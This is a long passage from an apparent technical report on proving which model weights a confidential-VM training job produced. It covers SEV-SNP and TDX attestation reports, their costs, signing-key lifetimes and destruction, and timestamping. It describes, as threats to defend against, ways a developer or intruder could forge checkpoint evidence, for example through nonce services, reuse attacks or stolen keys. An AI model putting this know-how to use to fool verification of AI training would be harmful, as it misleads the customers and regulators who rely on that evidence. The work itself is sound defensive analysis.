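A forger may not even need to break into the VM. Many confidential VMs run a small service that lets remote parties check them. The remote party sends a nonce, and the service copies it into the report data and returns the report. If the training VM runs such a service, and the service accepts a full 64 bytes, the developer can do the following:

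1. Write a false document for checkpoint 720, containing the digest of some other model.
2. Hash the document with SHA-512.
3. Send the hash to the service as a nonce.

The service returns a genuine report over the false document. A label inside the document doesn't help, because the forger writes the label too. To prevent this forgery, one measured program should control the report interface and build every document itself, putting any outside input in a single field of a document with a fixed label. As with an attested key, the image has to keep every other process away from the interface, for instance by running the reporting program at a more privileged VM level, which the report records.

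Even with a well-guarded interface, the program that requests the reports may misbehave even though its measurement is correct. *SinClave* (Gregor, Krahn and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this on Intel SGX, an older TEE that protects a single program instead of a whole VM. In its motivating example, a customer wants to run a Python application in the cloud, such as one built on PyTorch. The attacker starts the Python interpreter that the customer expects, so its measurement is correct, but configures it to load a malicious library. The library then impersonates the customer's application, passes attestation and receives the customer's secrets. The customer can't detect the swap, because the measurement covers only the initial state.

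Gregor and colleagues call this a reuse attack and argue that it threatens almost all applications, since almost all load libraries, data or settings after they start. A training job is a natural target because its core is usually a Python script that a general-purpose interpreter loads. If the image measures the interpreter but not the script, an honest script and one that copies in another model's weights produce the same launch measurement. The developer would get 720 reports with the right measurement, and any further reports would also leave out the script.

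Their remedy is to make each protected program a singleton, so that nobody can reuse its attestation for another copy, and to include the file system and secrets the program receives in what the customer verifies. This added between 1.03% and 13.2% overhead on real applications. They reject the older idea of building the configuration into the measured program, because the host could then read any secrets in it. That objection matters less for a training job, where the developer usually wrote the configuration and is the party whose honesty is in doubt.

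SEV-SNP's host data field suits this purpose. It holds a 32-byte value that the host supplies at launch and the firmware repeats in every report. The developer can set it to the hash of a job description like the one behind the run identifier, with the hash of the training script added. At startup, the measured software requests a report, reads the host data from it and refuses to load any file that doesn't match the description. Each of the 720 reports then identifies the job as well as the image, and the verifier compares the host data with the description that the customer approved. This works only if the launch measurement covers the software that enforces the match.

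## What reports cost to generate, store and check

Generating an attestation report every hour takes almost no time compared with hashing the checkpoint, which both designs require. Generating reports becomes slow when a VM needs hundreds of them per checkpoint, because one small processor produces the reports for every VM on an AMD server, and the host may limit how often each VM can request one.

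### The path of a request

On SEV-SNP, the training software passes its 64 bytes to the guest driver, which is part of the Linux kernel inside the VM. The driver encrypts the request, gives it the next message number and places it in memory that the host can read. The hypervisor then takes over. López (2026), in *Use mutex guard in snp_handle_guest_req()*, tidied the code that handles these requests in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. It works as follows:

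1. KVM takes a lock that belongs to this VM, so the VM can have only one request in progress.
2. It copies the encrypted request into its own buffer.
3. It sends the request to the AMD Secure Processor and waits while the firmware builds, signs and encrypts the report.
4. It copies the encrypted reply into the VM's memory and resumes the VM.

Any long delay comes at step 3, because the AMD Secure Processor handles requests from the whole server one at a time. It also launches new VMs and, as Asad and colleagues describe, installs each VM's memory encryption key in the memory controller. The controller can typically hold a few hundred keys, so a host with more confidential VMs than that has to keep swapping keys, which adds commands to the same queue.

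On Intel TDX, the Quoting Enclave on the host signs the report instead. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes a second Intel-signed enclave that certifies the Quoting Enclave's attestation key, so a verifier can trace the key back to Intel. Both enclaves run on the server's main processor cores, so signing requests from different VMs should not queue for one small processor.

A GPU signs its own report. The verifier first checks a chain of five certificates, two from the GPU and three from NVIDIA's driver, and confirms that NVIDIA hasn't revoked any of them. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, it then compares the report's 64 measurement records with a list of allowed values. For a VM with eight GPUs, that is 512 records at each startup.

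In the procedures described so far, the software collects GPU evidence only at startup. Refreshing it at every checkpoint would add 5,760 GPU reports over the 30-day job, eight times the number of CPU reports. Without that refresh, hourly CPU reports give the verifier no new information about the GPUs' firmware.

### Published timings

*EnclaveX* (2026), a system for running AI models in confidential VMs, includes one of the few recent measurements of attestation time. Attesting a TDX VM with one NVIDIA H200 GPU, on a server with two Intel Xeon 6900-series processors, took 1.16 seconds on average over 100 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.03 seconds.

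The measured time covers everything from when the VM began collecting its evidence to when it received the verifier's answer. A checkpoint signer only has to generate the evidence, so the figure is too high for that step. It is probably too low for a full check by a distant verifier, because the test verifier ran on the same server and had already downloaded Intel's certificates. It also skipped checking the quote's signature because the pre-production processor used a different Intel root key.

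The same test also timed a software signature. Once the hardware has attested to the VM, a module in the VM's kernel can sign statements about individual programs with its own key, much as a checkpoint signer would. Signing and getting a reply from a verification service took a mean of 0.015 seconds, about 1/80 of the time for the hardware attestation. The standard deviation was 0.15 seconds, ten times the mean, so one or two slow runs probably account for most of the mean.

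There seems to be no published measurement from 2025 or 2026 of an SEV-SNP report by itself, but a proposed change to Linux allows a rough estimate.

### One processor for the whole server

In June 2025 Dionna Glaze's *Add SEV-SNP guest request throttling* proposed letting KVM limit how often each VM can request a report. The AMD Secure Processor has no scheduler, only a lock that commands queue for. Launching a VM can take dozens of commands, and each may have to wait behind report requests from running VMs. Large cloud providers care a great deal about VM start times, so a tenant that requests reports in a tight loop can harm the provider and its other customers.

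Glaze tested the limit on a 256-core AMD Zen 3 server with 1 TB of memory. All but one of the VMs requested reports as fast as they could while the last one booted. With the limit set to one request per second per VM, the last VM typically booted in about 220 ± 50 milliseconds, whether the total was 4, 16, 32 or 64 VMs. With more than 64 VMs, the limit no longer ensured that the last VM launched reliably.

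In the largest successful test, 63 VMs were each allowed one report per second. If they all received their reports, each report took at most about 16 milliseconds of the processor's time. This figure is inferred from a test of boot times, and a newer processor may be faster, but it suggests that an idle server can generate a report in far less than the one second a VM must wait between reports.

The proposal leaves requests unlimited by default, and a host that sets a limit can't change it for a VM that is already running. Glaze notes that AMD's specification for communication between a VM and its hypervisor recommends limiting requests, and that the host has to choose limits whose total stays within the processor's capacity. An earlier version of the proposal, from November 2022, set a default limit of two requests every two seconds.

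Linux does not appear to have adopted the host's side of this. An automated build test showed that the June 2025 patch calculated a throttling interval but never used it. AMD's Tom Lendacky objected to a companion patch that treated a "busy" error from the processor's driver as a form of throttling, because the driver has no throttling and every request in the queue eventually goes through. Glaze dropped the companion patch and waited for reactions to the main one.

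In March 2026 Christopherson posted López's cleanup of the same function in *Fixes and lock cleanup+hardening*, and later applied it to KVM's development tree. The function had no rate limit before or after the cleanup, so the patch to add one had not been merged by then. A cloud provider can still run its own version of the kernel with a limit, and a customer may not know about it until requests start to fail.

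Support on the VM's side is older. *Add throttling awareness* (2023), which Linux did merge, makes the guest driver try again when the host answers that it is busy. Before that change, a throttled driver disabled the key it uses to communicate with the firmware, and the VM lost access to reports. Google's copy of the Linux *sev-guest* driver waits two seconds between attempts and retries for at most 60 seconds. The rest of the VM can keep working during the retries, which was one of Glaze's arguments for sending the VM a "busy" answer.

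### Hashing takes longer than signing

In both designs, the software has to read the whole checkpoint to compute its digest before signing. *Sentry* measured up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, an 8.6 GB model, on a 64-core AMD Threadripper CPU, depending on the hash function. Saving the same model to a file took 34 seconds. At the slowest hashing rate, a 100 GB checkpoint would take about five minutes to hash.

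Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, similarly estimate that hashing 100 GB with SHA-256 takes several minutes. But their estimate of 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 GB works out to only 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB. One to five minutes therefore seems reasonable for one checkpoint on a CPU. SHA-256 should be near the low end because modern CPUs have special instructions for it.

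GPUs hash much faster than CPUs. On an NVIDIA RTX A6000, *Sentry* achieved speedups over the CPU of up to 30 times with SHA-256 and up to 269 times with SHA-3, which CPUs compute more slowly than SHA-256. On an A100, a data-centre GPU, the best speedup with SHA-256 was 52 times, for GPT2-XL. If that speedup held for 100 GB, a job that took the CPU a minute would take the GPU just over a second. Spoczynski and Melara also expect GPUs to cut the time from minutes to seconds, but give no timings.

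Some of the speedup comes from a different way of hashing. The CPU baseline hashes the file from beginning to end, so it can use only one core. *Sentry* splits the model into 8,192-byte blocks, hashes them in parallel, and then hashes the results together in pairs until one digest remains. A multicore CPU could do the same, so the comparison probably exaggerates the GPU's advantage. The verifier must use the same block size and hash tree, because an ordinary SHA-256 hash of the file would give a different digest. It doesn't need the same GPU, as four different GPU models produced identical digests.

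GPU memory can be a constraint, since training usually fills most of it. The simplest version of *Sentry* first copies the model into one continuous block, which takes an extra 8.6 GB for GPT2-XL. A version that hashes the weights in place needs only 54 MB extra. The digest also covers the optimizer state, which is larger than the weights with common optimizers.

The verifier needs the GPU's evidence to trust a digest that the GPU computed, as with *Sentry's* signing key. Spoczynski and Melara expect hardware attestation of their GPU hashing only with Intel's forthcoming TDX Connect, which extends the VM's protection to attached devices.

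### The costs over 30 days

A limit of one request per second allows 3,600 requests per hour, and our example job makes one per hour. The table below compares the two designs for all 720 checkpoints. To be cautious, we use the full 1.16 seconds from *EnclaveX* for every hardware report, although that figure comes from Intel hardware and includes a GPU. For each software signature, we use the 8.94 milliseconds that *Sentry* took to sign one digest on a GPU.

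| | One attested key | A report per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware reports | 2 | 720, plus 2 at startup |
| Software signatures | 720 | None |
| Total time to produce them | About 9 seconds | About 14 minutes |
| Storage for reports and signatures | About 48 KB | About 720 KB |
| Signature checks, without certificates | 722 | 722 |

Fourteen minutes is about 0.03% of the 30 days. Hashing 720 checkpoints of 100 GB on a CPU would take between 12 and 60 hours, or roughly 2% to 8% of the job if training paused for each hash. Builders can avoid most of that delay by hashing on the GPU, or by copying the checkpoint into protected memory and hashing the copy while training continues.

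The storage figures assume about 1 KB per report and 64 bytes per signature. Both designs also need a short document for each checkpoint, which is 558 bytes in *Sentry's* format, or about 400 KB in total. The checkpoints would take 72 TB, so storage is not a reason to prefer either design.

Both approaches require the same number of signature checks because a verifier who accepts an attested key still has to check one signature per checkpoint. *Sentry* verified 128 signatures together on a GPU in 128 milliseconds, an average of one millisecond each. Even if each AMD report took ten times as long to check, a verifier could verify all 722 in about seven seconds.

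Certificates add little, because many reports share them. If the VM stays on one machine, the attestation key changes only once, with the firmware update at hour 300. The 720 reports then need two chip certificates and one intermediate certificate, and the verifier has to check each certificate only once. If the relaunched VM runs on another machine, the reports need a third chip certificate.

The Linux kernel documentation describes a second type of request that returns the report with any certificates the host has stored, so the software can collect both at once. The verifier still checks the certificates against AMD's root key.

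Hashing is also the largest part of the verifier's work. Checking only the final checkpoint requires hashing 100 GB, while checking all 720 requires downloading and hashing 72 TB under either design.

### A thousand reports per checkpoint

Training software usually splits a large checkpoint into many files, called shards, so that many GPUs can save their parts at once. Suppose the checkpoint in our example has 1,000 shards, and each gets its own report so that someone who receives one shard can check it separately. If the host allows one request per second, generating the reports for a single checkpoint takes about 17 minutes. Sending requests in parallel wouldn't shorten this, because KVM handles them one at a time and the firmware requires consecutive message numbers.

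The checkpoint takes even longer if the software requests each report as soon as it has the previous one. The host refuses the new request, and the guest driver waits two seconds before retrying. The VM then gets about one report every two seconds, and the checkpoint takes 33 minutes. Spacing the requests slightly more than a second apart avoids this wait.

Training can continue during those 17 minutes, but the evidence for the checkpoint remains incomplete. If the VM crashes after ten minutes, 400 shards have no report, and a relaunched VM can't request reports on behalf of the old one. A job that saves every 15 minutes falls further behind with each checkpoint, because it has time to generate only 900 of the 1,000 reports each checkpoint needs.

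With hourly checkpoints, the whole job would produce 720,000 reports, totaling about 720 MB. That is still tiny compared with the weights, and a verifier could check the signatures in 12 minutes at one millisecond each. The only serious overhead is waiting for the reports.

The length of that wait depends on who runs the host. A developer with its own servers can leave requests unlimited, and 1,000 reports would then take about 16 seconds if the estimate of 16 milliseconds per report is right. On a shared server, a burst like that would delay other customers' VMs, and Glaze's limit is meant to prevent such delays. Larger training jobs run on many machines, and since the limit applies to each VM separately, 125 VMs handling eight shards each would finish in about eight seconds.

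Signing with an attested key avoids the limit. At 8.94 milliseconds each, 1,000 signatures take about nine seconds. A builder who prefers hardware reports can combine the shard digests into one digest and request a single report for the whole checkpoint.

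## How long the signing key should live and how to destroy it

An attested key avoids the wait for hardware reports, but it sits in the VM's memory, and an intruder who steals it can use it for as long as verifiers accept its signatures. The damage depends on when the intruder gets in and how long the key remains in use.

### Three intruders

Suppose an intruder reads the signing program's memory once, at hour 100 of the 30-day job, but can't change anything. A bug that leaks memory would allow this, as would some attacks outside SEV-SNP's threat model. Asad and colleagues describe one such attack on older chips, in which the hypervisor infers a VM's data from patterns in its encrypted memory. Newer chips can stop the hypervisor from reading the encrypted memory, and a VM's launch policy can require this protection, so a verifier can check for it.

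With one attested key, an intruder who reads the private key once can copy it to a laptop and sign false checkpoints there, even two years later, with any step number, including checkpoint 1. Every signature verifies against the genuine report from startup. All 288 checkpoints from the first VM are therefore in doubt, including those it signed before the theft. The other 432 are safe because the relaunched VM signed them with a different key. With a fresh report for each checkpoint, the same read would not give the intruder a signing key.

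A second intruder controls the VM from hour 100 to hour 110. If there is a signing key, the intruder copies it and keeps forging signatures after losing access. Without one, the intruder has ten hours to request reports over any documents. At one request per second, collecting reports for a false history of all 720 checkpoints takes 12 minutes. Reports contain no clock time, so these remain valid after the intruder has left.

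Nonces limit that stockpile. If every document must include a nonce that the customer released in the same hour, the intruder can't prepare documents for checkpoints after hour 110. But nonces don't help against a stolen signing key, because the thief can sign each new nonce as it appears.

Neither design helps if the second intruder alters the weights at hour 105, because the genuine software then continues training from those weights and produces valid evidence for every later checkpoint.

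The two designs differ less if the signing program runs at a more privileged VM level, where an intruder in the operating system can't copy the key. The signing program can also reject a second request to sign the same step number, which prevents back-dating.

A third intruder arrives after the job has ended. If each checkpoint has its own attestation report, this intruder can't forge a report without stealing the chip's own attestation key. If the job instead signed its checkpoints with one attested key, the intruder needs only a surviving copy of that key.

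| Intruder | One attested key | A report per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Reads memory once, at hour 100 | Can sign any checkpoint as the first VM, anywhere and indefinitely | Finds no signing key, but may find the VM's message key |
| Controls the VM for ten hours | Same, and can also corrupt the training | Can stockpile reports for ten hours and corrupt the training |
| Arrives after the job | Can forge everything the key covers if one copy survives | Finds nothing useful in the VM |

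### The VM's message key is also a secret

A VM that signs nothing still holds a secret, the key it uses to communicate with the firmware. According to AMD, the firmware generates four random message keys at launch, one for each VM privilege level, and puts them in a page of the VM's encrypted memory. Anyone who reads that page can write a report request containing any report data, and the firmware can't distinguish it from the VM's own.

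The thief also needs the host's help, because only the host can pass requests to the firmware. That stops an outsider with no access to the server, but not a developer who trains on its own machines.

Using the stolen key can also reveal the theft. The thief's request uses up a message number that the VM expects to use, so the firmware rejects the VM's next request. According to *virt/sev-guest* (Gonda, 2022), after an error a guest driver may only repeat exactly the same request or stop using the key, because the encryption isn't safe if two different messages share a number. The training software would lose access to reports and should treat that loss as an alarm.

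A thief who controls the host all the time can avoid setting off the alarm. The thief can use the key to decrypt each of the VM's requests, change its number and encrypt it again, then do the reverse with the reply. The thief can also wait until the VM has made its last request.

Unlike a signing key, a message key stops working once the host decommissions the VM. The firmware answers requests only while it has an active record of the VM, which AMD calls the guest context. Decommissioning makes that context unusable, and a relaunched VM gets new message keys.

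But the host decides when to decommission the guest context, and nothing in AMD's specification seems to force it to do so when the training software exits. A dishonest host with a stolen message key could probably keep the context, and with it the ability to request reports, until it reboots the server, even if the VM has stopped running.

Privilege levels reduce this risk too. The trusted module that can hold a virtual TPM runs at the top level. Asad and colleagues explain that it wipes its own message key from the shared page after startup. The operating system keeps only the keys for less privileged levels, and the firmware won't use those to produce a report marked with the top level. A verifier who accepts only top-level reports will therefore reject any report a thief requests with the operating system's keys.

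### Four possible lifetimes

A builder can use one signing key for the whole job, for one VM boot, for a fixed interval or for one checkpoint. The table compares these choices for the 720 checkpoints. As before, its last column assumes an illustrative 1 in 10,000 chance per hour that an intruder reads the key from memory.

| Lifetime | Keys, each with its own report | Checkpoints that one stolen key can sign | Expected number of checkpoints exposed |
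|---|---|---|---|
| Whole job | 1 | 720 | 50 |
| One VM boot | 2 | 288 or 432 | 26 |
| 24 hours | 30 | 24 | 1.7 |
| One checkpoint | 720 | 1 | 0.07 |

The last column is roughly proportional to the key's lifetime. If a key signs L hourly checkpoints, the chance of losing it is about hL, and each loss exposes L checkpoints. The job uses 720/L keys, so the expected total is:

> (720/L) × hL × L = 720 × h × L

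These figures apply only to an intruder who reads memory once and leaves, because one who stays in the VM collects each new key as the software creates it.

Shorter key lifetimes help only if verifiers know which checkpoints each key may sign. Otherwise, someone who steals the key for day 5 could sign checkpoints from other days. The software should therefore write the permitted range of training steps into the document whose hash goes in the key's attestation report. Verifiers then reject signatures on checkpoints outside that range.

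A new key for every checkpoint requires 720 hardware reports, the same number as putting each digest directly in the report data, and it adds a secret to protect. This gains nothing when a checkpoint has a single digest. It is more useful when a checkpoint has 1,000 shards, because one report can cover a key that signs all of them and is then destroyed.

### After the restart on day 12

*Integrating Intel SGX Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (Knauth, Steiner and colleagues, 2018) describes RA-TLS, which puts attestation evidence into the certificates that servers use for encrypted connections. The server program runs in an Intel SGX enclave, generates a new key pair every time it starts and never saves it. Generating a key takes little computation, a key that is never saved is less exposed, and an attacker has no saved state to roll back. Knauth and colleagues suggest that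 long-running services might also change the key periodically, with a new attestation quote each time.

The relaunched VM in our example would follow the same rule:

1. Check the evidence for checkpoint 288 and load it.
2. Generate a new signing key.
3. Request a report whose data covers the new public key, the run identifier and the hash of signed message 288.
4. Send the report to the customer before checkpoint 289 exists.

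The crash destroyed the old key before it could sign a handover, so the new report has to contain the link. The link also limits what the first intruder can do with the stolen key. Message 288 depends on every earlier message through the chain of hashes, so once the customer has the second report, nobody can replace checkpoint 1 without breaking the link. An intruder could still replace checkpoint 288 and its evidence in storage before the relaunched VM checks them, so that the VM accepts the forgery.

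Before a planned restart, the old VM can sign a handover that lists its last checkpoint. If the handover is missing, the customer should ask why the VM stopped.

As an exception to their rule, Knauth and colleagues let an operator keep the same key after a restart by sealing it, which means encrypting it with a key tied to the enclave's identity. Sealing is riskier for checkpoints than for network connections. With the connection settings they favour, someone who steals a server's key later can't decrypt sessions that have already ended. But a verifier must still be able to trust a checkpoint's signature two years later, so an old signing key is still worth stealing.

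On SEV-SNP, the VM would ask the firmware to derive the sealing key. The firmware starts from the chip's attestation key and always mixes in the host data and the privilege level. The VM's software chooses whether to mix in the launch measurement and the policy. If it omits the measurement, the developer can boot a different image on the same chip and get the same sealing key. If it omits the policy, the developer can boot the correct image with debugging allowed and read the signing key from memory.

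Mixing in both still doesn't tie the sealing key to a single VM, because the report ID can't be mixed in. Ten VMs launched from the same image with the same settings on the same chip would all derive the same sealing key, so all ten could unseal the signing key and use it to sign checkpoints from rival training branches.

The third intruder could also target the sealed file. AMD lets newer firmware derive keys for older TCB versions so that updated machines can still read old data. The file may therefore remain readable on that chip for years, and the host can keep any number of copies. If the VM relaunches on another machine, the new chip derives a different key and the training job can't decrypt the file. Sealing the key brings all these risks and saves only one report request, which takes about a second.

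### Ending the job

After the final checkpoint, the measured software should destroy the key in this order:

1. Sign a closing statement that lists the run identifier, the last step number, the digest of checkpoint 720, the hash of the last signed message and every public key the run used.
2. Send the statement to the customer and wait for a receipt.
3. Overwrite every copy of the private key.
4. Request a hardware report over a short record that the key is gone, then overwrite the message keys.
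5. Shut down the VM, so that the host can decommission it.

If the software erased the key before the customer had the closing statement, a network failure could make a finished run look unfinished. A verifier who has the statement can reject a later "checkpoint 721" or a second version of checkpoint 720. A thief with a surviving copy of the key could sign a rival statement, so a public log entry showing which statement existed first helps.

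Overwriting every copy of the key is hard. Compilers sometimes remove code that overwrites memory the program never reads again, so programmers need a function designed for erasing secrets. The cryptographic library may hold its own copy, and a system like *Sentry* has another in GPU memory. Python, the usual language for training scripts, copies data freely and has no reliable way to erase it. This is another reason to put the key in a small separate program.

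The step 4 report is optional, and it proves less than it seems to.

### Snapshots, swap and crash dumps

Copies of the key can also leave the VM, though some are harmless because the hardware encrypts them. When the hypervisor moves a VM's memory pages to disk, the firmware first encrypts them with a key from the guest context. Once the firmware destroys that context, the host's copies and whatever remains in ordinary memory are useless. CPU caches hold the VM's data unencrypted, but the firmware won't reuse the VM's encryption slot until the host has flushed them.

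Migration is an exception because an exported guest context includes the key that decrypts the pages on disk. Together, the context and pages form a snapshot that someone could later restore, with the signing key inside. The launch policy and code review that prevent migration attacks also prevent this.

The VM's own operating system is a bigger danger, because the hardware doesn't protect what the operating system writes to disk. If Linux runs short of memory inside the VM, it may move pages containing the private key to a swap file on storage that the host owns. The signing program can prevent this by locking its pages in memory, but hibernation still saves all of memory to disk, including locked pages.

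Administrators often configure Linux to save a copy of memory when the kernel crashes, so that someone can find the cause. With that setting, the day 12 crash after checkpoint 288 would have written the signing key to disk, where anyone debugging the crash could read it. A dump of the signing program alone would also expose the key. The image for a training VM should disable swap, hibernation and both kinds of dump, and those settings should be in the measured part of the image so that a reviewer can confirm them.

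### What a verifier can know about deletion

A verifier can check in the source that the measured code includes a function to erase the key, and in the image that swap and dumps were off. The verifier can't tell from either whether the function ran or whether someone copied the key first. Copying a key leaves the original unchanged, so later evidence can't reveal the copy.

An intruder who controls the VM could request the report in step 4 and still keep the key. The verifier gets no evidence of the hardware's own clean-up either, because when the host decommissions a VM, the firmware returns a status code to the host but no signed receipt.

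Deletion is still worth doing because it makes the third intruder's task much harder. But a verifier shouldn't treat a record of deletion as stronger evidence than the code review behind it.

### Keys that protect earlier signatures

A forward-secure signature scheme keeps one public key but repeatedly updates the private key with a one-way function, erasing the old version each time. Someone who steals the current private key can't work out the earlier ones.

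In the 30-day job, the software could use a different key pair each day and derive all of them from a chain of secret seeds:

> key pair for day i = derive("sign", seedᵢ)
>
> seedᵢ₊₁ = H("next", seedᵢ)

At startup it picks a random first seed, computes all 30 public keys and hashes them together in pairs until one value remains. It puts that value in the report data and erases everything except the first seed. At the end of each day, it computes the next seed and overwrites the old one. A verifier checks a signature from day 5 with that day's public key, plus five hashes that connect the key to the value in the report.

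An intruder who reads memory at hour 100, on day 5, finds seed 5. The intruder can use it to compute the keys for days 5 to 30 but can't reverse the hash to get seed 4, so the 96 checkpoints from the first four days are safe.

With a single attested key, the 97.2% chance at hour 288 applied to every checkpoint from the first VM. If the software updates a seed every hour instead, a thief has to steal the seed by hour i to forge checkpoint i, so the chance that checkpoint i is safe from a stolen seed is (1 − h)ⁱ. For checkpoint 1 that is 99.99%, and it doesn't fall later.

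Separate random keys, each with its own report, protect later checkpoints as well as earlier ones. Thirty reports take about half a minute, so daily keys are usually the better choice. Forward security is most useful when reports are hard to get, or for protecting the checkpoints between two reports. It also works only if the old seeds are erased, since a crash dump from day 1 would expose every key that follows.

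### One-time keys

Key-insulated schemes divide the signing key's life into sessions. A separate device holds a master secret and supplies a new private key for each session, while the public key stays the same. A stolen session key exposes only its own session, not earlier or later ones. Gurevin, Jin and colleagues, in *Secure Remote Attestation with Strong Key Insulation Guarantees*, object that the thief can still sign anything within that session. Expiring session keys by clock doesn't fully solve this, because the thief can act before the deadline.

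One proposal is a one-time signature whose key, if leaked after signing, can sign only the message already signed. In a toy version for two-bit messages, the signer creates four secrets, A0, A1, B0 and B1, and publishes a hash of each. To sign the message 10, the signer reveals A1 for the first bit and B0 for the second, and erases A0 and B1. Anyone can check the signature by hashing the revealed secrets and comparing the results with the published hashes. To change the message to 11, a forger would need B1, which the signer has erased.

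In the full scheme, the message and the verifier's nonce select which secrets the signer reads. The design assumes an attacker who can see everything in the main processor, including keys fused into the chip, but can't change what it computes. A separate co-processor generates the secrets and accepts no input. It writes them to a special memory that releases only the selected ones and automatically erases the rest. Gurevin and colleagues found that signing was faster than with the ECDSA signatures Intel SGX uses, and that the rate of key generation limited performance. Signing one checkpoint per hour would stay far below that limit.

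Gurevin's team designed its scheme for the hardware's own attestation signatures, but the same idea applies to checkpoints. SEV-SNP lacks the co-processor and memory that the scheme uses, so software in a VM can only imitate it by creating the secrets just before each checkpoint and erasing the unused ones immediately. An intruder who reads memory at a random moment in the hour would probably find nothing useful. The scheme doesn't stop an intruder who controls the VM from asking the signer to sign a false checkpoint, because the team assumes that nobody can tamper with the computation.

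### Short-lived keys in software signing

Software developers face a similar choice, because anyone who steals a long-lived release key from a build server can sign malicious updates. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, avoids storing such keys. Its signing tool creates a key pair in memory. A certificate authority then checks the developer's login and issues a ten-minute certificate for the public key. The tool signs the release and discards the private key.

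The certificate expires long before most people install the software, so verifiers use an entry in a public log to check that the developer signed during the certificate's ten-minute lifetime. A key stolen from a discarded memory image a month later is useless, even if the deletion failed.

The checkpoint design replaces Sigstore's certificate with the attestation report and the developer's login with the launch measurement. Unlike the certificate, which has a start and end time, an SEV-SNP report contains no time. Changing the signing key every day limits which steps a thief can sign, but it can't make the key expire unless the verifier has other evidence of when each signature existed.

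## Establishing when a checkpoint was signed

An SEV-SNP attestation report contains no time, so two reports from one VM can look alike whether the firmware made them a minute or a month apart. The training software could write the time into each checkpoint's document or signed message, but in many TEEs the only clock is outside the TEE, as Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues point out in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334, 2023), the IETF's general description of remote attestation. A developer who controls the host can set its clock back a week, and unmodified training software will then sign the wrong date.

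### Timestamps, nonces and epoch identifiers

Birkholz and colleagues describe three ways to judge how old a piece of evidence is. The simplest is a **signed timestamp**. The VM writes the time into the evidence, and the verifier accepts the evidence as fresh if:

> time of checking − time of generation < threshold

The verifier chooses the threshold, which has to allow for some disagreement between the two clocks. A timestamp gives an exact time, but only if the VM's clock is right, so the verifier also needs evidence about how the VM synchronizes its clock.

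With a **nonce**, only the verifier needs a clock. The nonce shows that the VM produced the evidence after the verifier chose the value, but not exactly when, so the verifier uses the time of sending instead:

> time of checking − time of sending the nonce < threshold

This test can reject a fresh report if the network is slow, but it can't accept an old one. Suppose the verifier sends a nonce at 12:02, the VM obtains its report at 12:03 and the verifier checks it at 12:07. The report is four minutes old, and the verifier can conclude that it is less than five minutes old.

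An **epoch identifier** works like a nonce that many parties share. A distributor regularly sends a new value to the VMs and the verifiers. Each VM puts the latest value in its evidence, and a verifier accepts evidence containing any value on its list of recent ones. This shows that the VM made the evidence after the epoch began, provided nobody could guess the value in advance. Only the distributor needs a clock, and the verifier doesn't have to store a nonce for every request.

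The weak point is delivery, because an attacker who delays the identifiers on their way to a verifier can make old evidence look fresh, even if someone has compromised the VM in the meantime. A secure channel can reveal missing, altered or out-of-order identifiers, but Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that it can't stop a delay.

The methods can also be combined. Newer AMD processors can give a VM a cycle counter that the hypervisor can't alter. The counter measures elapsed time but doesn't give the calendar date. For such clocks, RFC 9334 suggests one nonce exchange to find the offset from the verifier's clock, after which the VM can timestamp any number of messages. If the exchange takes a minute, the timestamps are accurate to about a minute. They still depend on the software that writes them, so someone who steals a signing key can sign a checkpoint with any timestamp.

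### A new signature on old information

A fresh nonce shows that a signature is recent, but the signed information may be much older. RFC 9334 gives the example of a device that saves values at boot and signs them only once it has a network connection and a nonce. It leaves the signer responsible for making sure that those values are still current.

In the 30-day job, the launch measurement in the report for checkpoint 300 is 12 hours old, because the VM relaunched at hour 288. By checkpoint 720 it is 18 days old, even though the firmware signs it again every hour. If the verifier trusts the VM to measure elapsed time, it can add the age of the information to the nonce test:

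> (time of checking − time of sending the nonce) + (time of generation − time of measurement) < threshold

For the launch measurement at checkpoint 300, the left side is about 12 hours and five minutes. A verifier with a one-hour threshold would reject every report after the VM's first hour, and requesting another report wouldn't help because only a relaunch produces a new launch measurement. Separate limits for the signature's age and the VM's running time therefore make more sense.

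The weights can also be older than the signature. If a flaw in the measured software lets the developer load last year's model, a fresh nonce won't reveal the model's age.

RFC 9334 also warns that the machine's state may change just after it produces the evidence. A verifier can make this gap short enough to accept, but no method removes it. A checkpoint's digest stays correct whatever happens to the VM afterwards, so the danger is to later checkpoints.

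### After one moment, before another

The threshold test suits a verifier who has to decide now whether to trust a running machine. It doesn't work two years after the job, because evidence that old would exceed any useful threshold. The later verifier has to establish when the evidence was generated, for example to tell whether the VM produced it before or after researchers broke its hardware.

That takes two bounds:

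- **Not before.** The evidence contains a value that nobody could have predicted before a known time.
- **Not after.** A trusted record from a known time contains a hash of the evidence.

A nonce supplies only the first bound. Nothing stops a forger from putting a two-year-old nonce into a message written today.

Software can get a trusted timestamp under the RFC 3161 standard by sending a hash to a time-stamp authority, which returns a signed token containing the hash, the time and a serial number. *Epoch Markers* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) describes these authorities as the most common providers of secure timestamps. The authority never sees the checkpoint or its evidence. But someone who steals the authority's key can backdate tokens, so a theft casts doubt on every token whose time isn't confirmed by other evidence.

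A transparency log is a public append-only record that can supply the same bound with less trust in one operator. The operator hashes the entries together in pairs until one value remains, then signs that value with the time and the number of entries to produce the log head. To prove that an entry is in the log, the developer presents the hashes that connect it to the head. In a log with a billion entries, each proof needs about 30 hashes of 32 bytes, or just under a kilobyte, so the proofs for all 720 checkpoints take about as much space as the 720 reports.

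An operator could still lie about the time or show different versions of the log to different people. Many logs therefore have independent witnesses, who check that each new head extends the previous one and then sign it too. Once witnesses have a copy of a head, the operator can't insert an entry before it without contradicting that copy.

A log entry from Tuesday shows that the evidence, the digest and the weights all existed by Tuesday, since nobody can compute a digest of weights that don't exist yet. The "not before" bound covers only the signature or report that contains the nonce. It would cover the weights too only if the training depended on the unpredictable value, for instance by using it to shuffle the data. A verifier could confirm that only by rerunning part of the training.

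### Nonces for verifiers who arrive later

A verifier who checks a checkpoint after the training job has finished can't send the job nonces, and may not trust the customer's records of nonces sent earlier. For example, a regulator might suspect the customer and the developer of colluding.

A public random value can replace the nonce. The drand network, run by a group of independent organisations, publishes a new random value every few seconds. Anyone can later check a value against the network's public key and work out when it appeared. The members have to cooperate to produce each value, so the developer could get one early only by colluding with enough of them.

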